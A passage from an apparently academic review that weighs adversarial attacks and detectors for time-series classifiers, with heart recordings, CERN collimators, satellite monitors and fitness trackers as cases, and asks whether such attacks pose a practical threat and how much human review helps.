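Other researchers have used the link between detection and classification to build better defences. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lets the defender see a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before answering. In theory, adding the option to reject inputs lets such a defender tolerate changes three times as large, although the method may fail to find a suitable classifier. The practical version reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attack, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier classifier, which could neither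 see the batch nor reject inputs. Because it needs a batch, the method would suit a laboratory that processes many recordings together better than a doctor with one patient.

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) address the computational caveat in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* by limiting the computing power of both attacker and defender. They prove that, for classification, a defense that detects attacks is possible exactly when a defense that answers correctly despite them is possible. This equivalence fails for some generative tasks, where many outputs can be right.

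*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), an expanded version of the work, considers an attacker with roughly the square of the defender's computing resources. It shows that every learnable classification task then has either a successful defence or an attack that fools all such defenders. The attacker may submit any input, not just a slightly changed one, so the result complements Tramèr's theorem. A hospital can't use the new result to determine which of the two outcomes applies to classifying its heartbeat recordings.

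### Evidence from time series

The most striking fall in detection comes from BlackTreeS, the black-box attack by Ding and colleagues. They report a fall from 90.9% to 6.8%, mentioned earlier, and another from 100% to 6.8% "in some cases". Both figures are for the LSTM on the UWave dataset, but they compare BlackTreeS with different earlier black-box attacks. White-box PGD, the least detected of the other attacks, had a detection rate of only 27.3% there, so the fall from PGD to BlackTreeS is much smaller.

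The 6.8% is six of the 88 test series, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 14%. The attack's low success rate on this network counts only errors that produced the one class, of eight, that the attacker wanted.

The result for a convolutional network is more worrying. BlackTreeS and one of the earlier attacks both succeeded on every series, but the detector flagged 5.7% of the series altered by BlackTreeS and all of those altered by the earlier attack. The undetected success rates are therefore 94.3% for BlackTreeS and 0% for the earlier attack.

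These results apply to one fixed detector, an autoencoder. Ding and colleagues designed BlackTreeS with this kind of detection in mind, but the attack gets no feedback from the detector while it runs, so it is only partly adaptive. A different detector might do better. Kim and colleagues' SVMs detected SparseFool well, and SparseFool, like BlackTreeS, changes few points, though its changes can be larger.

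Anomaly detectors are themselves vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tariq, Le and Woo attacked three of them with FGSM and PGD, using changes of about 0.1 standard deviations. On data from a Mars rover, PGD reduced one detector's F1 from 0.950 to 0.687. Attacks prepared on a simpler substitute model reduced the detector's F1 to 0.727, so an attacker would not need access to the detector.

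The Korean Aerospace Research Institute used another of the three to monitor a satellite. After the researchers reported the weakness, the detector's developers reproduced the attack on the deployed system, which went offline while they looked for defences.

The plots from these experiments mostly show false alarms, with anomaly scores above the threshold even for normal data. This is hard to reconcile with the published F1 of 0.50 for the satellite monitor, because about 1% of its data were anomalies and flagging everything would normally give an F1 of about 0.02. At either score, the attack had made the monitor useless. An attack that sets off every alarm could stop the system from working or lead its users to ignore it, but it would not get a mislabelled heartbeat past a detector.

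Adaptive attacks do not always work well. Sokerin and colleagues found that taking the discriminator into account improved iFGSM and PGD but worked poorly with SimBA, which they think is because the discriminators had difficulty recognising that attack. This is only mildly reassuring for defenders, because a discriminator too weak to guide SimBA may also be too weak to catch it. SimBA also needed too many iterations for some classifiers, which could matter if a system limits how often a user can submit a recording.

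### Does detection raise the attacker's cost?

Even if no detector is unbeatable, a good one may make attacks harder. Carlini and Wagner's results give this some support. The table shows the average L2 size of a successful attack with and without each detector.

| Detector | Dataset | Without detector | With detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for attacked images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
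| Network reading internal layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Repeated random predictions | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Comparison with training images | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |

An increase of 10% hardly matters, but the two largest increases made the changes almost visible to people. On CIFAR-10, the random-prediction detector raised the required size of the changes fivefold, but they were still imperceptible.

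The same increases might matter more on a line plot. If an attack normally shifts points by 2.5 millimetres on a ten-centimetre plot, an 86% increase would bring the shifts to about 4.6 millimetres. A detector could then help indirectly by forcing attackers to make changes that a reader would notice. Nobody seems to have tested this combination of detector and human reader on time series.

Combining several detectors is another option, but it raises the false alarm rate. If five independent detectors each catch half of all attacks and flag 5% of clean series, together they catch 97% of attacks and flag 23% of clean series. Carlini and Wagner tested a chain of detectors that rejected an image if any one of them flagged it. Against their stronger attack, the chain flagged 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. The gain in detection is also smaller if the detectors check for similar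 things, since one attack may then evade them all.

Retraining avoids some of these false alarms. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, lists retraining as a reactive defence, along with detecting new attacks promptly and checking the classifier's decisions against true labels. But a defender can retrain only on attacks that somebody has noticed, and the most useful examples are the ones the detector missed. Checking against true labels could find some of them, for instance when a later diagnosis contradicts the classifier.

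Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 re-test of image-classifier defences that do extra work on each input. None of them improved on ordinary defences under adaptive attack, and all of them increased the computation needed for each prediction.

Researchers could test whether retraining forces the attacker to make larger changes to the series. They would hold the false-positive rate at 1% and, after each round of adaptation and retraining, record the smallest ε at which half of the attacked series are both misclassified and unflagged. If that value rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the shifts on the plot would grow from about 1.3 to 3.8 millimetres, and a test with human readers could show whether they notice the difference. If it stayed at 0.05, the attacker would have found another weakness each time.

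## What the scores say about practical threat

An attack that gets past a well-trained detector has still only produced a wrong label in an experiment. Critics of attack success rates argue that a wrong label does harm in practice only if four conditions hold:

1. The change reaches the deployed classifier and still fools it.
2. The series keeps its true class, so the new label really is wrong.
3. The series passes every check, whether by a detector or a person.
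4. Someone acts on the wrong label, or a machine does, and the action causes damage.

If each rate covers only the attempts that met the earlier conditions, the share of attempts that do harm is a product:

harm = fools the real system × keeps its class × passes the checks × leads to a harmful decision

In the CERN study, for example, one attack changed only 23.3% of predictions once its inputs went through the real chain. If 90% of the inputs that changed a prediction keep their true class, 40% of those pass the checks, and 25% of those that pass lead to a harmful decision, then about 2% of attempts do harm. Only the 23.3% comes from an experiment, so the 2% is an illustration rather than an estimate of the danger at CERN.

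### Where an attack can fail

Reaching the signal is often the hardest part of an attack. In most studies, the attack edits a stored file, which in practice would require access to the device, the network or the database. But signals can sometimes be altered without contact. Chen and colleagues point to a 2013 experiment that disturbed the measurements of cardiac devices with low-power electromagnetic emissions, and they suggest that an adversarial perturbation could reach a device the same way. They tested their own attack only in software.

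A change can also be so large that it alters the true class, in which case the classifier's new answer is correct. Human or automated checks stop other attacks. Sokerin and colleagues argue that both people and models find anomalies more easily in time series than in other kinds of data, but the studies with clinicians showed that this depends heavily on the attack and on what the reader can compare the series with.

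The last condition fails when a wrong label leads only to another check. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, discuss a number plate altered to fool traffic cameras. A misread plate would send the photograph to a human reviewer, who could read it. Fink and colleagues describe two errors in collimator alignment at CERN. If the network misses the correct alignment, the operators have to repeat the scan and lose time. If it reports alignment at a poor angle, they may stop too early and the collimator performs worse. A single success rate counts both errors equally.

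### Why a low rate may not be reassuring

The product gives the chance of harm per attempt, and an attacker may have many attempts. With a 2% chance each time, at least one of 50 independent attempts would do harm about 64% of the time. But the defender may stop the attacker before then, since checks that flag 60% of attempts would give about 30 warnings over those 50. A low undetected success rate therefore protects a system well if someone investigates the flags and blocks the source, but poorly if the system only discards each flagged series.

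Some attackers don't need to escape detection. If a detector flags 850 altered heart recordings and a clinician needs five minutes to review each one, the reviews take about 71 hours of clinical time. All 850 would still count as failures for the attacker under the undetected success rate.

Detectors can also miss more attacks in use than they did in the published test, because a hospital that receives too many false alarms may raise the detection threshold to a level that makes them manageable.

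The most serious objection to the human check is that many signals never appear on a screen. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, consider it infeasible for clinicians to examine every recording from continuous heart monitoring, which is a large part of the reason for using a classifier. If no one plots a recording, even a conspicuous kink won't alert anyone to an attack.

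### How much difference human review makes

Suppose a service classifies 100,000 series a day, 100 of them attacked, and its staff have time to look at 1,000. If they choose those 1,000 at random, they see 1% of the attacks on average, so they would catch about one a day even if they recognized every attack they saw.

The alternative is to look at every series a detector flags. The table compares the two policies for reviewers who recognise every attack they see and for reviewers who recognise 60%.

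| What people review | Series reviewed | Attacks among them | Caught by perfect reviewers | Caught at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| All flags (detector catches 90%, false-positive rate 1%) | 1,089 | 90 | 90 | 54 |
| All flags (detector catches 10%, false-positive rate 1%) | 1,009 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| All flags (detector catches 90%, false-positive rate 10%) | 10,080 | 90 | 90 | 54 |
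| Random 1,000 of those 10,080 flags | 1,000 | 9 | 9 | 5 |

Reviewing the inputs a detector flags catches 90 times as many attacks as reviewing inputs at random, for almost the same amount of work. When attacks are rare, this advantage is roughly the detector's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate. It falls to 10 times when an adaptive attack cuts the true-positive rate to 10%, and to about 9 times when there are more false alarms than staff can review.

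The results of human studies matter much less when reviewers check only a random sample of series. The two clinicians found 95% of the PGD versions and 62% of the smooth ones. If reviewers did as well on a random 1% of all series, they would catch 0.95% of the PGD series and 0.62% of the smooth ones. The smooth attack is far less visible, but that would give an attacker almost no advantage under random review.

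Although these rates don't show it, random review could reveal that an attack is under way and supply examples that the detector missed. With 100 attacked series a day, perfect reviewers would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one each day, and over a week they would almost certainly find some.

### Heart recordings

*Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (Ono, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) lists several parties who might want a false diagnosis. A patient might hide an irregular rhythm to avoid the cost of treatment, while hospital staff might invent one to bill for unnecessary procedures. A device manufacturer could build the tampering into the product. Insurers and pharmacies might profit too, but they rarely have access to the device and would need an accomplice.

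Wiedeman and Wang also see fraud as the main motive. Some clinics already exaggerate diagnoses to increase payments, and insurers may in future ask for a matching diagnosis from an algorithm as proof. Malware could produce that match by altering the recording before analysis, without modifying the classifier.

The direction of a classification error affects whether a clinician sees the recording. Wiedeman and Wang want classifiers to flag abnormal or uncertain recordings for clinicians. An attack that makes a healthy heart look ill would then send the recording to a clinician, while one that makes an ill heart look healthy would keep it from being reviewed. A score that pools both directions hides this difference, as does a human study in which someone reviews every recording.

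Ono and colleagues tested how much of an attack's effect survives outside software. The system they attacked split a recording into single heartbeats and assigned each to one of five classes. An attacker can't know the next heartbeat in advance, so they used one prepared disturbance that had to work on any beat and at slightly different positions. It also had to survive noise filters and be small enough not to create false beats when the software split the recording.

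The researchers prepared one disturbance to imitate premature beats from the upper chambers of the heart (class S) and another to imitate those from the lower chambers (class V). In simulation, the first succeeded 65.4% of the time and the second 56.2%. They then added the disturbances by wire to the live signal from one healthy volunteer, with 40 injections in each two-minute trial and ten trials for each condition.

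| Average per trial | No attack | Aimed at class S | Aimed at class V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats classified as S | 11.6 | 16.4 | not the target |
| Beats classified as V | 0 | not the target | 3.1 |
| Extra beats in the target class | – | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra beats per injection | – | 12% | 8% |

The hardware success rates are therefore about a fifth and a seventh of the simulated ones. The figure for class S is also uncertain, because the classifier mislabelled almost 8% of this healthy person's beats without any attack and the published averages include no measure of variation between trials. The result for class V is clearer, because the classifier assigned no beats to that class in the control trials.

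Counting only the intended class may understate an attack's effect. During the attack aimed at class V, the classifier seems to have put about 45 beats per trial in abnormal classes other than V, compared with about 12 without an attack. The attack would have worked much better for someone who just wanted the monitor to report abnormal beats than for someone who needed a particular false diagnosis, who would have mostly failed.

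Ono and colleagues point out that a fraudster doesn't need a high success rate, because three or four premature beats in a row may be enough to raise concern. If errors were independent, the rates in the table would produce at least three consecutive S beats in about 18% of two-minute recordings under attack and about 6% of those not under attack, so a clinic that treated patients based on this classifier alone would have a problem even without attacks. Real errors probably cluster, which would raise both percentages.

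The disturbances were large, at 19% and 40% of the full height of a heartbeat, and Ono and colleagues concede that a specialist looking at the recording would be suspicious. The attack also relied on full knowledge of the classifier, and they conclude that hospital staff with inside information are the most likely attackers. This undermines the human check. The person who should notice the odd curve could be the one who caused it, and detection rates from independent readers don't apply to that case.

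### How much noise is normal

A reader or detector will find an altered recording suspicious only if it looks worse than ordinary ones. Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied the effects of ordinary noise in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*. They filtered the heart recordings of 2,678 people, then added real noise from three sources: slow drift of the baseline, movement of the electrodes and movement of the patient.

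The combined natural noise was 5 to 10 decibels below the heart signal, so its typical size was between 32% and 56% of the signal's. Most studies of the UCR archive use FGSM with ε = 0.1, which changes a standardised series by 10%. The natural noise was therefore three to six times as large as the attack. A cardiologist used to such recordings would have no reason to suspect an attack of that size unless its shape looked strange.

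This comparison is limited because Venton and colleagues chose a high noise level so that they could measure an effect, and most of the original recordings were nearly free of noise. An attack might be hard to notice in a recording from someone jogging but stand out in one from a patient lying still.

Noise also causes errors without any attacker. Networks trained and tested on clean recordings had F1 scores of 0.70 and 0.79 with two different ways of turning the signal into an image. When the same networks were tested on noisy recordings, F1 fell by up to 0.18. Networks trained and tested on noisy recordings lost 0.05 or less. A wrong label on a noisy recording is therefore poor evidence of tampering.

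The same problem applies to detectors. Suppose a detector flags 1% of clean recordings and 30% of noisy ones, and a fifth of all recordings are noisy. Its overall false-positive rate is 6.8%, or about 6,800 false alarms a day in the service described above, where staff can review 1,000. If the service had measured the false-positive rate only on clean archive data, it would have expected about 1,000 false alarms a day.

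### Industrial and power monitoring

In an industrial plant, the people who can alter a signal are mainly staff and intruders already inside the control network. Such an intruder may have simpler ways to cause damage than fooling a classifier. Electricity meters are more exposed, because customers have them at home and pay less when the reading is low.

In the CERN system, an expert may be able to check both the sensor signals and the network's probabilities, and numerical methods then refine the chosen angle. Alignment also takes place during commissioning or special test periods, with low-intensity beams that reduce the risk. A wrong label could do lasting harm only if these safeguards failed. However, Fink and colleagues expect future colliders to rely more on automation, so the human check may not last.

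Industrial noise is often easier to measure than noise from patients, since the same sensors record the same process for years. Fink and colleagues based their noise limit on the normal fluctuations of their sensors and made it deliberately generous. A change within that limit would be hard to distinguish from normal operation by size alone. Their results can't be transferred to a power grid, where the sensors, the noise and the people watching are all different.

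### Consumer sensors

Cheating is best documented for step counters and activity trackers, whose owners have complete control of the sensor. *Making Activity Recognition Robust against Deceptive Behavior* (Saeb, Körding and Mohr, 2015) mentions a life insurer that offered a 15% discount to customers who were active for at least 15 minutes a day. Fortune (2016) describes people who attached trackers to hamster wheels, power tools and dogs to win office competitions. Sixth Tone, a news outlet that covers China, reports on gadgets that generate thousands of steps while the owner rests, for rewards that include coffee and fast-food coupons.

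None of these people computed a perturbation. The sensor recorded real movement, and the curve might look like walking to a person as well. There is no original series, so a distance from the original can't be measured.

Saeb and colleagues tested how well such crude methods work against a classifier. They asked 14 people to make a phone register walking while they sat, and sitting while they walked, and paid them two dollars for each success. The phone beeped whenever it recognised the true activity, so participants could adjust their movements. Ten of the 14 succeeded at least once, and most participants fooled the classifier more than 95% of the time in their first attempt. After each success, the researchers retrained the classifier on the deceptive movements, and eventually every participant failed.

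The retraining also improved accuracy on people whose data was not used in training. A classifier trained only on normal movement from 13 participants was right about 47% of the time on the remaining participant's deceptive movements. Adding deceptive examples to the training data raised this to 84%, with no noticeable loss on normal movement. The study's summary reports a rise from 38% to 84%, but the 38% comes from classifiers trained on a single person. Accuracy may also fall below 84% if people adapt to the new classifier, because the participants had only tried to fool earlier ones.

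Here there is too much data for routine human review, and automated detection is hard because normal behaviour varies widely. People carry phones in pockets, hands and bags, and they walk in different ways. However, each error usually costs the company very little. The table compares the three settings.

| Setting | Who could alter the signal | Who looks at it | How noisy clean data are |
|---|---|---|---|
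| Heart diagnosis | Patients, hospital staff, manufacturers | Clinicians, often only for flagged recordings | From very clean to badly disturbed by movement |
| Industrial or power monitoring | Staff, network intruders, customers with meters | Operators, often through alarms or the classifier's output | Often measurable in advance for each sensor |
| Consumer sensors | The owner | Usually nobody | Highly varied because people use the devices differently |

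### What real attackers do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that people who attack machine-learning systems use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given adversarial defences a low priority. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in 2023, they reported that they had searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that were caused by adversarial examples.

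Researchers also examined web pages that had confused a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector's results for about 9,000 pages were uncertain enough to need an expert. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data, and the others the researchers examined used tricks known for decades.

As of 2026, there seems to be no documented case of a criminal using an adversarial perturbation against a deployed time-series classifier. The closest is the attack on the Korean satellite monitor, which the monitor's own developers carried out. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020, updated 2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a gradient-based attack by researchers on a commercial malware scanner. It also includes a real fraud, but the fraudster used wigs and forged driving licences to fool an identity check.

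The absence of known attacks is limited evidence that none occur, because a successful hidden attack would look like an ordinary classifier error, and few organisations investigate those. Apruzzese and colleagues say only that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence that they do, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues instead of a new search.

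Gilmer and colleagues give a reason to expect crude methods to remain common. In their classification, some attackers must keep an altered input indistinguishable from the original, others need only preserve its content or avoid suspicion, and others can use any input they like. They found no compelling example of a real system in which an attacker had to keep the input indistinguishable. Knocking over a stop sign, for example, is easier than altering it imperceptibly and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

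Attacks on time series are usually constrained by the need to avoid suspicion, since the reader has no original for comparison. A study that shows people single recordings and asks whether they are genuine comes much closer to measuring suspicion than L2 does. Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attack in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the classifier to make an error. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, this attack succeeds on one input in ten, and no perturbation detector can find it.

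### Testing for weakness without an attacker

Experiments can be useful even when the attacks they test pose little practical threat. Besides defence against real attackers, Carlini and colleagues give two reasons for studying adversarial examples, which are to find a system's worst-case behaviour and to measure how far machines remain from human abilities. They illustrate the first with a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests would have only a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, while a deliberate search might find it quickly.

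The CERN study models sensor noise rather than a saboteur. For about 21% of the test windows, the search found a disturbance within the generous noise limit that changed the prediction. Further training on such disturbances reduced this share to about 14%. At double the limit, the same training reduced the share from 61% to 42%. Accuracy on normal data stayed essentially the same, at 94%.

The 21% doesn't predict how often noise will cause an error, because ordinary noise would have to take a very particular shape to have the same effect. The random noise that Cong and colleagues added to brain recordings usually did little damage. But the true share of vulnerable windows may be higher, since the search can miss disturbances that would work.

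Visibility matters much less in this kind of test. If a classifier changes its diagnosis because of a small sawtooth that any cardiologist would notice and ignore, it relies on something cardiologists don't use. Wiedeman and Wang interpret adversarial vulnerability as a sign that a model relies on accidental patterns in its training data. A new electrode or recording device could disturb the same patterns without an attacker. An adversarial change still has to preserve the true class, and for a safety test it should also resemble something the equipment or the patient could produce.

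The two purposes can lead to different decisions about the same defence. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of image classifiers in which one hardened model beat the ordinary one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A step-counting company could estimate how often attackers are present from its records of cheating. A hospital has little basis for such an estimate. It might still choose the hardened model if tests showed that the model also made fewer mistakes on recordings with loose electrodes.
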